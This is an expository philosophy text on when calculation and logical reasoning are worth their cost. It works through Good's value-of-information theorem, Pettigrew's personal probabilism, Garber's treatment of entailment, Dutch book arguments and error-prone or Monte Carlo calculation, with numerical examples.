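Real calculation takes effort, and Hacking used Good's theorem to work out when the effort pays. The example is a bettor who faces a mathematical question with two possible answers. A simple bet on either answer is worth 80 cents to the bettor, and calculating first is worth $2.40 before any costs. One set of stakes that produces these figures is a win of $2.40 for a correct bet and a loss of 80 cents for a wrong one, with credence 0.5 in each answer:

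| | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the first answer | +$2.40 | −$0.80 | $0.80 |
| Bet on the second answer | −$0.80 | +$2.40 | $0.80 |
| Calculate, then bet | +$2.40 | +$2.40 | $2.40 |

Free calculation would therefore add $1.60. If each step of the calculation costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50, which leaves 90 cents, or 10 cents more than an immediate bet is worth. Seven steps cost $1.75, which leaves 65 cents, or 15 cents less than an immediate bet is worth. The bettor should calculate if the answer is six or fewer steps away and otherwise bet at once.

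Pettigrew gives the general rule. If finding out which $E_i$ is true costs $r$, measured in units of utility, the agent should find out whenever

$$r \;<\; \sum_i \sum_{w \in E_i} c(w)\,u(a_i,w) \;-\; \sum_w c(w)\,u(a,w).$$

For Hacking's bettor, the right side is $1.60 and $r$ is 25 cents times the number of steps.

The rule treats the cost as known, but the length of a calculation is itself a mathematical fact, and the agent may be unsure of it. Suppose the bettor thinks the calculation is equally likely to take two steps or twelve. Finishing it would take seven steps on average, which is too many. But the bettor could try two steps, then bet without the answer if the calculation has not finished. The two steps would cost 50 cents and give an even chance of a bet worth $2.40 or one worth 80 cents, provided that failing to finish is not evidence about the answer. The expected value after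 costs is $1.10, compared with 80 cents for betting at once. If the calculation has not finished after two steps, the bettor should stop, because the remaining ten would cost $2.50 and add only $1.60 to the value of the bet.

If people may be uncertain of logical truths, there seems to be no way to criticise someone who never bothers to reason. Pettigrew uses the rule to answer that such a person is irrational if the reasoning would have been worth the effort to them. Someone competent in logic has no excuse for doubting that if neither $A$ nor $B$ is true, then $A$ is not true, because a moment's thought would settle it. A logic teacher who doubts De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", is irrational for the same reason, while a beginner who would have to work hard to derive them may not be. Pettigrew therefore needs no general boundary between obvious truths and difficult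 ones.

People may also want to know an answer when no decision depends on it. Pettigrew therefore proves a second version of the theorem, in which the agent aims for accurate credences rather than good bets. One can measure a credence's inaccuracy as its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 then has an inaccuracy of 0.25 either way, and calculating the answer reduces this to 0. Free information never raises the agent's expected inaccuracy, and lowers it if the agent gives positive credence to a result that would change their credences. To decide how much effort a calculation is worth, the agent needs an exchange rate between accuracy and other goods. If removing a full unit of inaccuracy is worth $4, then removing 0.25 is worth $1, and the bettor should take up to three steps at 25 cents each and would break even at four.

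### Thinking about whether to think

To apply the rule, the bettor has to work out the expected gain from calculating, which itself takes some calculation. They could first work out whether that smaller calculation is worth the effort, but the same question then arises about this new calculation, and so on without end. If every decision had to wait for an answer at every level, no one could rationally decide anything. Savage may have had something like this in mind when he suspected that a theory that allowed for the time and effort that thinking takes would lead to paradox.

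Hacking's theory stops the regress by holding people only to what they know. Someone who has not worked out the gain from calculating does not know that calculating is the better option, so they can bet at once without violating the theory. They can stop at any level and act on the estimates they already have.

This reply avoids the paradox, but it makes laziness harder to criticise. The terms in Pettigrew's inequality are the agent's own credences and utilities, so the inequality can be true of an agent who has never noticed it. If such an agent is still obliged to calculate, they must already have the right answers about what their calculations are worth, which is a small part of logical omniscience. If only agents who have worked out that the inequality holds are obliged to calculate, no one can criticise people who never ask whether they should think.

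This matters little in Hacking's example, since multiplying a few stakes by a few credences is quick, but it matters for harder problems. A mathematician considering a new approach to a conjecture may not know whether it will take a week or a lifetime, and finding out may be as hard as proving the conjecture. Halpern and Pass faced the same limitation when they left out the effort of finding the best program. An agent with credences about a calculation can use Good's theorem to work out what the calculation is worth, but the theorem does not supply those credences or make them easy to use.

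### Does free reasoning require omniscience?

For an agent with unlimited computing power and memory, the cost $r$ of reasoning is zero. Pettigrew concludes that Good's theorem requires such an agent to be logically omniscient, provided that logical knowledge comes immediately and uses up no resources or opportunities. The agent need not know every empirical fact, because observation would still have a cost. Logical omniscience would then follow from the theorem for unlimited agents, instead of being assumed for all agents.

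The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because free information has positive expected value only if it might change what the agent does. An agent with no decision that depends on the trillionth digit of pi would gain no expected utility by computing it. The accuracy version of the theorem covers such cases, but only if the agent values accuracy for its own sake and already has some credence in the statement, which it would not have in a conjecture it had never considered.

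The theorem also gives an agent no reason to check an answer they are certain of without grounds. Suppose an unlimited agent has credence 1 that a particular digit of pi is 7, but has not computed it, and the digit is actually 2. Personal Probabilism permits this, because an agent may give zero weight to a world they have not ruled out. By their own credences, computing the digit would improve neither their decisions nor their accuracy. Excluding such cases would require the further assumption that the agent gives positive credence to every possibility they have not eliminated.

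The proviso that knowledge comes immediately also matters. Skyrms's agent never acted because one more free experiment was always available. An agent who could always prove one more theorem would be in the same position unless they could prove them all at once. Immediate knowledge is easy to imagine for formulas like Peirce's Law, since each truth table has finitely many rows. But no mechanical procedure can decide every arithmetical statement. Even if every step were free, an agent would have to complete infinitely many of them to be omniscient about arithmetic.

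Dogramaci objects to requiring logical omniscience even as an ideal. An ideal theory can be one that ignores real limits, as physicists ignore friction, or one that describes a person who follows every norm of rationality perfectly. Dogramaci sees no reason to think that such a person would have unlimited memory or speed. "Calculate faster!" is no more a norm of rationality than "dance faster!", and no one is at fault for failing to count the jellybeans in every jar. Dogramaci also follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who advised people not to clutter their minds with consequences of their beliefs that don't interest them.

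Pettigrew's argument withstands much of this, because it applies only to agents who actually have unlimited powers, and clutter would not burden them. But Harman's point about interest does apply to them. If an unlimited agent is still unsure of the answer to a question, they should work it out whenever the question bears on their choices or they want to be accurate about it. This requires much more of them than the theorem requires of Hacking's bettor, but it does not require them to know every logical truth.

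### What counts as ruling out an answer

The restated theorem relies on a distinction between worlds the agent has ruled out and worlds the agent has not. Dogramaci doubts that a theory of this kind can make the distinction definite enough to require anything of the agent. Dogramaci was criticizing a proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which the relevant worlds are those that might be actual as far as the person is concerned. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.5 that it will snow, and 0.75 that it will do one or the other. If they think that rain and snow exclude each other, the last credence should be 1. But we can always describe them instead as thinking that it might both rain and snow, in which case 0.75 is permissible. Dogramaci argues that this more charitable description has no drawback and is therefore always the correct one, so no one ever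 violates the theory. A student who follows a proof, accepts all its premises and still doubts the conclusion could use the same defense.

Pettigrew replies that the charge confuses two claims. Even if there is no statement that everyone must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of some statements. Pettigrew has taught logic many times and repeatedly derived the formula (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), and so has ruled out every world in which it is false. Ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes. The first normally causes the second, but a lapse could leave Pettigrew with credence 0.5 in the formula, which would be irrational.

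The reply works if there is a fact about what a person has ruled out that does not depend on their credences. Pettigrew mostly leaves open what this fact is, but suggests as one possibility that a person rules out a world when a reliable process, such as a careful deduction, ends in a set of worlds that does not include it. On that account, the student who has followed the proof has ruled out the worlds where its conclusion is false, whatever they later say might be true. Dogramaci had asked defenders of Williams's view for independent constraints of roughly this kind.

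Dogramaci's own solution returns to Hacking's idea of knowledge, with two amendments. First, the rules apply only to statements the person has considered or ought to have considered. Second, they depend on what the person is in a position to know, since otherwise people could escape the rules by refusing to believe things. Someone is in a position to know what follows by a simple step from what they already know, but not a remote consequence for which they have no proof. One of the rules, which is enough for the digit game, is that if a person is in a position to know that exactly one of several statements is true, their credences in those statements should add up to 1.

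Personal Probabilism requires certainty about any statement that is true in all of one's personally possible worlds. Another objection is that someone could fail to realise that a statement has this property, just as they can fail to realise that a formula is a logical truth, so the original problem returns in a new form. Pettigrew denies that this can happen, arguing that a person has to rule out the worlds where the statement is false by their own mental activity, and cannot do so without realising it.

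This seems right for a single statement. Suppose someone proves $A$ on Monday and "if $A$ then $B$" on Tuesday. A world in which both are true and $B$ is false is logically impossible, but it remains personally possible until they put the two together and infer $B$, so they may still doubt $B$.

The reply is less convincing for several credences taken together. Suppose a mathematician has five conjectures arranged in a ring, has proved that each is incompatible with its two neighbours, and has credence 0.45 in each. The credences in any two neighbours add up to 0.9, which is acceptable because it is below 1. But at most two of the five conjectures can be true, because any three would include a pair of neighbours. If the mathematician bought a ticket on each conjecture that pays 1 if it is true, at a price equal to their credence, they would spend 2.25 and get back at most 2. They would lose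 money in every world they have not ruled out, but could easily fail to notice. They may not break Dogramaci's rules if they have considered only the conjectures and the neighbouring pairs.

The proof of Good's theorem also cannot begin in such a case, because no credences $c(w)$ in the mathematician's personally possible worlds could give each conjecture a probability of 0.45. Replacing logical possibility with personal possibility makes the required coherence much easier to achieve, but agents may still have to calculate to find out whether they have achieved it.

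### Treating an entailment as a single sentence

Garber wanted to keep the ordinary probability axioms and simplify the language in which the agent has credences. He compared the usual theory to a scientific robot that has to express everything in one complete language. He preferred a model closer to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to the current problem. The scientist can enter "$h$ entails $e$" as a single sentence with no internal structure, so it is true in some states and false in others, and can have a credence between 0 and 1.

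To give the new sentence some of its usual meaning, the agent must also have credence 0 in all three of these together: $h$ is true, $h$ entails $e$, and $e$ is false. Garber proved that an agent can follow this rule and have coherent credences strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence about what entails what, except those that say a statement true by its form entails one false by its form. Those sentences must get credence 0.

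Garber developed this approach to explain how a theory can gain support from evidence that scientists already have. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein proposed the field equations of general relativity, so the anomaly itself was not news. The news was that the equations entailed it. Let $h$ be a theory and $e$ a fact of which the scientist is already certain. One of Garber's examples has these credences:

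| | $h$ true | $h$ false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ entails $e$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $h$ does not entail $e$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A scientist who works out that $h$ entails $e$ should raise their credence in $h$ from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A rule like Good's weakened axiom, which only sets the credence in $e$ given $h$ to 1, would require no change because that credence is already 1.

These credences also give the derivation a value in Good's sense. Suppose the scientist may take a bet that wins 1 if $h$ is true and loses 1 if it is false. On their present credences the bet is worth −0.2, so they would decline it and get 0. Now suppose they can first find out for free whether $h$ entails $e$. They have a 0.4 chance of learning that it does, and the bet would then be worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If they learn that it does not, they decline the bet and again get 0. The derivation is therefore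 worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that Garber's account has serious internal difficulties, that no account like it can solve the puzzle about old evidence, and that the standard theory has a straightforward solution. A failure to explain old evidence would not in itself affect Good's theorem, which requires coherent credences about entailments and does not depend on how scientists confirm theories.

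A more relevant limitation is that Garber's agent must still be certain of every sentence that is true by virtue of how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine its parts. If $p$ and $q$ are sentences of the agent's language, the student who doubts Peirce's Law is still incoherent. People can't meet even this reduced requirement, since a truth table for 30 basic sentences has more than a billion rows. In 2004, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed restricting the agent's reasoning at any given time to a more limited language. Pettigrew thinks Good's theorem makes this restriction unnecessary, since agents can use whatever reasoning is worth the effort.

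Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane have doubts about both Garber's and Gaifman's weakened logics, including one about what a bet on a sentence such as "$h$ entails $e$" pays. Suppose $h$ does entail $e$, and a bookmaker sells a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if it does. The bookmaker will lose 0.6 whatever happens, and de Finetti's test was meant to identify prices that guarantee a loss. The price counts as coherent only because Garber includes a state in which the ticket pays nothing, although that state cannot occur.

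A defender of personal possibility can answer that the bookmaker could not have foreseen the loss and that, as with the bet on the sixth digit of pi, no one can exploit the price without knowing the answer. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved statements. He considers arbitrage, meaning riskless profit from badly set prices, by traders with limited computing resources.

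It is still unclear how anyone would settle the bet. If the ticket pays only when someone produces a proof before a deadline, it is a bet on whether a proof will appear by then. A mathematician might have credence 0.9 in a conjecture but credence 0.1 that anyone will prove it this year, and would then value the ticket at 0.1. Without a deadline, they might wait forever. In either case, the ticket's fair price is a poor measure of credence in the conjecture. The difficulty is much smaller for Savage's bettor and Hacking's, because the calculation they are considering would also settle the bet.

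## Changing one's credences after a calculation

Good's proof requires the agent to have coherent credences about the possible answers. It also assumes that after the calculation, the agent's new credences will be the old ones conditional on the result. Pettigrew gives the example of a logic student who draws a truth table with two rows to check whether the formula p → (p → p) is always true. The rows could come out in four ways, and the student has credence 1/4 in each, so their credence that the formula is true in both rows is 1/4. After the first row comes out true, only two of the four possibilities remain, and this credence rises to 1/2. When the second row also comes out true, it rises to 1.

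The usual argument for coherent credences does not show that the student should move to a credence of 1/2 after the first row, rather than to 0.4 or 0.9, so that claim needs a separate argument.

### Bets at one time and bets over time

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The Dutch book argument for coherence constrains conditional credences, but only through the prices an agent accepts at a single time. Garber's scientist had credence 0.4 that a theory $h$ entails a known fact $e$, and credence 0.3 that $h$ both entails $e$ and is true. The scientist's fair price today for a ticket that pays 1 if $h$ is true, with a refund if $h$ does not entail $e$, is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Any other price would expose them to a Dutch book. But suppose the scientist finds tomorrow that $h$ does entail $e$, and then has credence 0.6 in $h$. The argument does not rule out this change, because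 today's credences are coherent and tomorrow's can be too.

Hacking noticed this gap in 1967 and, according to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, was the first to point it out. The missing premise, which he called the *dynamic assumption*, is that people who learn something adopt their old conditional credences as their new credences.

The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument for the missing premise, in which a bookmaker offers bets at different times. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Teller publicized the argument in 1973, and Lewis published his own version in 1999. The argument works for calculations as well as observations. Suppose the scientist plans to change their credence in $h$ to 0.6 if the derivation succeeds, and a bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker first sells the scientist the ticket on $h$ for 0.75 and, for 0.04, a second ticket that pays 0.10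 if $h$ entails $e$. If the derivation succeeds, the bookmaker buys back the ticket on $h$ for 0.60.

| | $h$ entails $e$ | $h$ does not entail $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on $h$ | −0.75 + 0.60 = −0.15 | 0 (refund) |
| Ticket on the entailment | −0.04 + 0.10 = +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Scientist's total | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Every price is fair by the scientist's credences at the time, yet the scientist loses either way. The bookmaker needs to know the scientist's plan but not whether $h$ entails $e$. The loss therefore differs from the one on the sixth digit of pi, which only someone who knew the digit could arrange.

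The argument applies only to people with a plan. If the scientist has no plan and ends up at 0.6, the bookmaker cannot tell in advance which tickets to sell. Arguments of this kind are also controversial because, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* explains, they appear to support the further requirement that, supposing one's later credence in a statement will be $r$, one's present credence in it should be $r$. That requirement seems wrong for someone who expects to make mistakes in the meantime.

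Peter Brown gave another argument in 1976, which uses Good's way of valuing information. Pettigrew explains that if exactly one of the possible results is true, conditionalizing has at least as high an expected utility, by the agent's present credences, as any other plan for responding to them. For example, the derivation was worth 0.2 to the scientist because they would take the bet on $h$, which won or lost 1, if the derivation succeeded. A scientist who planned to keep their credence in $h$ at 0.4 whatever happened would always decline the bet and give up the 0.2.

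### Learning what one had no sentence for

The scientist had a credence in the sentence "$h$ entails $e$" before proving it, but people can also learn things in which they had no credence. The agent described earlier had credences in only three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and then realised that $C$ was the sentence "$A$ or $B$". This ruled out four of the eight personally possible worlds. But the agent had no prior credence in the statement that $C$ is "$A$ or $B$", and so had no credences conditional on it.

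Pettigrew argues that adding a sentence for everything the agent could learn cannot always avoid the problem. Suppose a scientist has a credence in "$h$ entails $e$" but has not yet grasped what it means. To grasp it, they must rule out the worlds in which $h$ is true, $h$ entails $e$, and $e$ is false. If we gave the scientist a sentence describing those worlds, they would then have to grasp how that sentence relates to its parts, which is the same problem.

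The agent also needs sentences about entailment. Without them, Garber's scientist, who is already certain of $e$, could not become more confident in $h$ by discovering that $h$ entails $e$.

For learning without a sentence, Pettigrew proposes superconditioning. Philosophers had already used it for perceptual experiences that are hard to put into words, which Richard Jeffrey had treated with a rule of his own. Superconditioning starts from the weights on personally possible worlds that Personal Probabilism requires. If $\lambda_w$ is the weight of world $w$, and $v_w(X)$ is 1 when $X$ is true in $w$ and 0 when it is false, the agent's present credence in a sentence $X$ is

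$$c(X) = \sum_{w} \lambda_w\, v_w(X).$$

If the agent learns that the actual world is in the set $E_i$, and the worlds in that set have some positive weight, the new credence is

$$c_i(X) = \frac{\sum_{w \in E_i} \lambda_w\, v_w(X)}{\sum_{w \in E_i} \lambda_w}.$$

The agent drops the worlds outside $E_i$ and scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. The agent must start from the same weights for every result they might learn.

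In Pettigrew's example, the agent knows that the third sentence is "$A$ or $B$" and has credences of 1/4 in $A$, 2/3 in $B$ and 3/4 in "$A$ or $B$". They are drawing a truth table that will show whether $A$ and $B$ are both true.

| World | Weight | $A$ | $B$ | $A$ or $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $A$ true | 1/12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only $B$ true | 6/12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
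| Neither true | 3/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence before** | | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| **After learning that both are true** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **After learning that they are not both true** | | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

If the truth table shows that $A$ and $B$ are not both true, the first row drops out and the other weights add up to 10/12. The new credence in $A$ is then 1/12 divided by 10/12, or 1/10.

Pettigrew proves that a plan for changing one's credences avoids a sure loss over time exactly when it is a superconditioning plan. Brown's argument does not help here because it uses the agent's present credences to calculate each plan's value, and the agent may have no credences in some of the relevant worlds.

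Only one set of weights fits the credences in the truth-table example. In other cases many sets fit, and they can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in $A$, 0.4 in $B$ and 0.5 in $C$, and has not yet noticed that $C$ is "$A$ or $B$". Both of these sets of weights reproduce the three credences:

| World | First set | Second set | Possible if $C$ is "$A$ or $B$"? |
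|---|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| None true | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Only $A$ true | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| Only $B$ true | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| Only $C$ true | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| $A$ and $B$ true, $C$ false | 0 | 0.3 | No |

When the agent realises what $C$ is, the first set of weights makes them certain that all three sentences are true, and the second set makes them certain that all three are false. A third set would leave their credences unchanged. None of these responses exposes the agent to a sure loss, so the betting argument gives them very little guidance.

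The choice of weights also affects the value of the realisation. Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 1 if $A$ is true and loses 1 if it is false. With credence 0.3 in $A$, they decline it. If they plan with the first set of weights, they will take the bet once they realise what $C$ is. Under the first set, the chance to find out is worth 0.1, because the agent has a 0.1 chance of taking the bet and winning. Under the second set, the same plan is worth −0.1, because the agent has a 0.1 chance of taking the bet and losing.

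Pettigrew's general version of Good's theorem holds for the weights the agent bases the plan on. On Pettigrew's account, an agent whose credences fit many sets of weights is required to choose an option only if it is best by every set. Finding out what $C$ is is not best by every set here, so the agent is not required to find out. The agent could use one set for everything, but they would then in effect have a credence in each of the eight worlds.

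### Conditionalizing takes work

Conditionalizing is itself a calculation, and a limited agent may learn a result without drawing its consequences. Suppose someone suspects that $2^p - 1$ is prime whenever $p$ is prime, having checked that 3, 7, 31 and 127 are prime. While working on something else, they multiply 23 by 89 and get 2,047. They now know that 2,047 is not prime, but they may not notice that it equals $2^{11} - 1$ and so refutes their conjecture.

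An agent who has not noticed that the conjecture implies that 2,047 is prime has not broken Pettigrew's rules, because a world in which the conjecture is true and 2,047 is not prime is still personally possible for them. But an agent who has noticed every relevant connection must still revise all the credences that the result affects. Revising the hundredth credence may take as much work as revising the first, and an agent deciding whether to calculate should count this work along with the work of the calculation itself.

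An agent who fails to draw the consequences of a result wastes the calculation but does themselves no other harm. If Garber's scientist proves that $h$ entails $e$ but leaves their credence in $h$ at 0.4, they decline the bet, as they would have without the proof. A calculation can make an agent worse off only if it leads them to a worse choice than they would have made without it.

### When an agent doubts its own updating

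Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that they will conditionalize. Skyrms's prisoner lacked this certainty because of a worm in his brain, but Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary people should lack it too. Whether someone will conditionalize is an empirical question, and psychologists have found many situations in which people do not. A rational person can plan to conditionalize and still doubt that they will, just as a runner can plan to finish a race and doubt that they will finish.

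In one of Neth's examples, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, winning \$1 if she is right and losing \$2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. Each bet is worth −\$0.50, so she declines. Seeing the first toss should make no difference. But Ann has a small credence, $\varepsilon$, that if she sees it she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and take one of the bets. Looking at the first toss is therefore worth −$\varepsilon/2$ dollars by her present credences, and she should refuse to look, even if she would in fact have reasoned perfectly.

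Neth also has an example in which the first toss is useful. The coin may be biased, and if the first toss lands heads, Ann's credence that the second will too should rise to 2/3. She can now make an even bet of \$1, which would then be worth \$1/3. She can also make a bet that wins \$2 or loses \$10, which would be worth −\$2. If she overreacts to the first toss, she will choose the larger bet. (Neth supposes that she becomes 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets are equally good, so she has to be slightly more confident than that.) The same applies to tails. If her credence that she will overreact is $\varepsilon$, looking is worth

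$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1/7. Below that, she should look in spite of her doubts.

Neth proves that for any agent who gives positive credence to failing to conditionalize, there is some decision before which they should refuse free information. Neth also proves that such doubts never make information more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's departures from conditionalization are unrelated to which act is actually best.

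That assumption is less secure for calculation than for coin tosses. Someone working through a proof may end up more confident than they had planned because they noticed something else along the way. Such departures from the plan tend to bring credences closer to the truth, and the possibility of making one can add to the value of calculating. This person arguably learned more than the result they had planned for, but they could not have listed the extra discovery among the possible results beforehand.

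### A calculation that may go wrong

Mistakes in arithmetic can have the same effect as Ann's lapses. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in a mathematical statement $A$, and wins 1 for guessing correctly whether it is true. Guessing now is worth 0.8. The agent can first do a free calculation, but whichever answer is right, they have probability $s$ of slipping and becoming certain of the wrong one. Calculating first is worth $1 - s$, which is less than the value of guessing now when $s$ is greater than 0.2.

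The agent's mistake is to treat the answer they reached as the truth. What they have actually learned is that their working ended in that answer, and they should conditionalize on this instead. With an error rate of 0.3, their credences before calculating should be:

| | $A$ true | $A$ false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working ends in "true" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Working ends in "false" | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

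If the working ends in "false", the credence in $A$ should fall from 0.8 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The agent still guesses that $A$ is true, as they would have without calculating, so the calculation hasn't helped them. It also hasn't left them worse off, as Good's theorem requires. Pettigrew describes a more general result by Miriam Schoenfield that when evidence can be false, or when several possible pieces of evidence can be true together, the best plan is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence.

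An agent who ignores the error rate sometimes does as well as one who allows for it. If the error rate is 0.1, both follow the calculation in this guessing game, and both have an expected payoff of 0.9. But suppose a correct guess still wins 1, a wrong guess loses 10, and the agent may decline to guess. Without calculating, either agent would decline and get 0. An agent who trusts the calculation completely always guesses, and has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. An agent who allows for errors guesses only if the working ends in "true", and has an expected payoff of 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.52.

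An agent who makes a mistake and becomes certain of the wrong answer also cannot recover by checking the work and conditionalizing on what they find, because conditionalization never raises a credence from 0. This is awkward for the view that deduction rules out worlds. Pettigrew suggested that a person rules out a world when a reliable process leaves it out. But a reliable process can be imperfect, and an imperfect one will occasionally rule out the actual world, which Good's theorem assumes never happens.

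### New hypotheses and finer distinctions

Someone who is thinking a problem through may also come up with a hypothesis they had never considered. Hacking's theory does not cover this case, because he restricted it to a fixed language. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.6 that one rule generates a sequence of numbers and 0.4 that another does, and then thinks of a third rule. Conditionalization can only move credence among possibilities that already have some, so it cannot give any to the third rule.

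*Learning the Value of Value Learning* discusses several proposals for such cases. One, *reverse Bayesianism*, preserves the ratios between the old credences. If the mathematician gives the new rule a credence of 0.5, the credences in the old rules drop to 0.3 and 0.2. But the ratios do not determine how much credence the new rule should get. The mathematician could have set aside some credence for "another rule" from the start, but Good's proof also requires a likelihood for every result in every state, and it is hard to say how probable a result would be under a rule no one has thought of.

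New ideas can also be about what to do. In an example from the same paper, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, fighting over the orange or dividing it. Then they realise they could divide it in different ways, and that the arborist mainly wants the seeds while the baker wants the rind.

The paper proves that this kind of thinking always has a positive expected value, under certain assumptions. Let $U_0(A)$ be the agent's present utility for an act $A$ that is now among the best available. Thinking will distinguish two versions of the act, with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$. Let $q$ be the probability of the first version, given that the agent does $A$. It must be strictly between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know in advance what the two versions will be, but has probabilities for how $u_1$, $u_2$ and $q$ will turn out. The main assumption, called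 the *refinement reflection principle*, is that the agent does not expect thinking to change the average value of the act:

$$U_0(A) = E[\,q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\,].$$

The agent must also give positive probability to $u_1$ and $u_2$ being different. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, so

$$E[\max(u_1, u_2)] > U_0(A).$$

Suppose the arborist values an unspecified half of the orange at 5, and expects to find that one kind of half is worth 8 and the other 2, each with probability 0.5. Once they know which is which, they can ask for the better half and get 8, a gain of 3.

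Good's theorem allows the gain from information to be zero, whereas the gain here is always positive, because Good keeps the available acts fixed and here thinking gives the agent new ones. If the arborist could tell the two halves apart but couldn't choose which to receive, the gain would disappear. The theorem also assumes that thinking doesn't reduce the agent's utility. When each new distinction reduces utility by a fixed amount and the gains steadily shrink, the paper's rule is to continue as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount. If the expected gains were 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and each distinction reduced utility by 1, the agent should make two distinctions.

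The theorem measures the gain by the utilities the agent will have after thinking, so it can imply a gain even when thinking goes wrong. Suppose the two halves are equally useful to the arborist, but tired reflection will make one of them, at random, seem worth 8 and the other 2. Each half's average is still 5, so both of the paper's assumptions hold, and the theorem still gives a gain of 3. By the arborist's present values, there is no gain. The paper sets such cases aside by treating the changes as a more precise specification of commitments the agent already has. This is a further assumption, because the refinement reflection principle concerns only the average. To conclude that thinking is worthwhile, the arborist must also trust the particular values that thinking will lead them to.

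## How reliable a calculation is and which results get reported

The agent who allowed for slips in their arithmetic knew how often they slipped. Good's proof requires the agent to know, for every calculation, how likely each result is given each possible correct answer. People seldom know these probabilities for their own reasoning, but they do know them for calculations that use random sampling.

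### Estimating pi with random points

Monte Carlo methods estimate a fixed quantity by running a random experiment whose odds depend on it. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe one for pi. It uses a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin and the square inside it with corners at (±1, ±1). The square has area 4 and the circle has area 2π, so a random point in the circle falls inside the square with probability θ = 2/π, or about 0.637. A computer picks many random points in the circle and counts those whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1. The fraction that do estimates θ, and 2 divided by that fraction estimates pi.

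An agent who is unsure of pi still has exact likelihoods here. Whatever θ is, the probability that $k$ of $n$ points fall inside the square is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

The method can settle the bet on the sixth decimal digit of pi. That digit is 2 only if θ is between about 0.63661970 and 0.63661990. Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine a run of $10^{16}$ points in which the fraction inside the square is 0.63661977236. Someone who started with credence spread evenly over all values of θ would then be more than 99.9% sure that the digit is 2. Each further digit takes about a hundred times as many points, so this is a very inefficient way to compute pi.

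The likelihoods raise no problem, but the starting credences do, because an agent who knows how the square was constructed knows that θ is 2/π, and the standard theory gives that number probability 1 from the start. Good's device for such cases was the *Statistician's Stooge*, an assistant who knows more than the statistician and passes on only what the statistician has asked to hear. The Stooge says that the region is a figure one could draw with ruler and compass, and reports whether each point fell inside it. θ is then an ordinary unknown for the statistician, who can have coherent credences about it, and Good's theorem applies to the sampling unchanged. At the end the Stooge, who knows that θ is 2/π, converts the statistician's conclusion about θ into one about pi.

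The device works by hiding relevant evidence, which is awkward for Good, who had used his theorem to defend taking all one's evidence into account. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that the Stooge still needs the hidden evidence to tell which points fell inside. They also ask how the statistician can state exactly what they know about pi, so that the Stooge can find a suitable substitute for it. A bettor working alone would have to act as their own Stooge and could not hide the square from themselves.

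### Starting from incoherent credences

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to allow incoherence and measure its degree. De Finetti's test shows only whether an agent is coherent. Coherent probabilities may fail it when rounded to ten decimal places or to two, although rounding to two places introduces much larger errors. The proposed measure divides the loss that a gambler can force on the agent by the size of the bets. For a single price on a mathematical constant, this gives the distance between the price and the constant. The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, so a credence of 0.1 in that statement has a degree of incoherence of 0.9, and a credence of 0.8 has a degree of 0.2. Calculation can therefore make an agent gradually less incoherent.

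An incoherent agent can also keep using Bayes's rule. Suppose a bookmaker has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in three answers, exactly one of which is correct, so the credences add up to 0.8 instead of 1. A customer wants to bet on the third answer against the first, with a refund if the second is correct. A coherent bookmaker would set the price by dividing the credence in the third answer by the combined credence in the first and third. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the incoherent bookmaker can do the same, charging 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, without increasing the bookmaker's guaranteed rate of loss.

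Their main result concerns an agent who keeps sampling and applying Bayes's rule. If the likelihoods are coherent and differ between any two values of θ, and the agent starts with positive credence density at every value, then with probability 1 the agent's credences concentrate on the true value and their degree of incoherence falls to zero. This holds even if the starting credences were incoherent. For example, someone who knows that θ is 2/π, but still spreads their credence evenly from 0 to 1, will converge on the right value without a Stooge.

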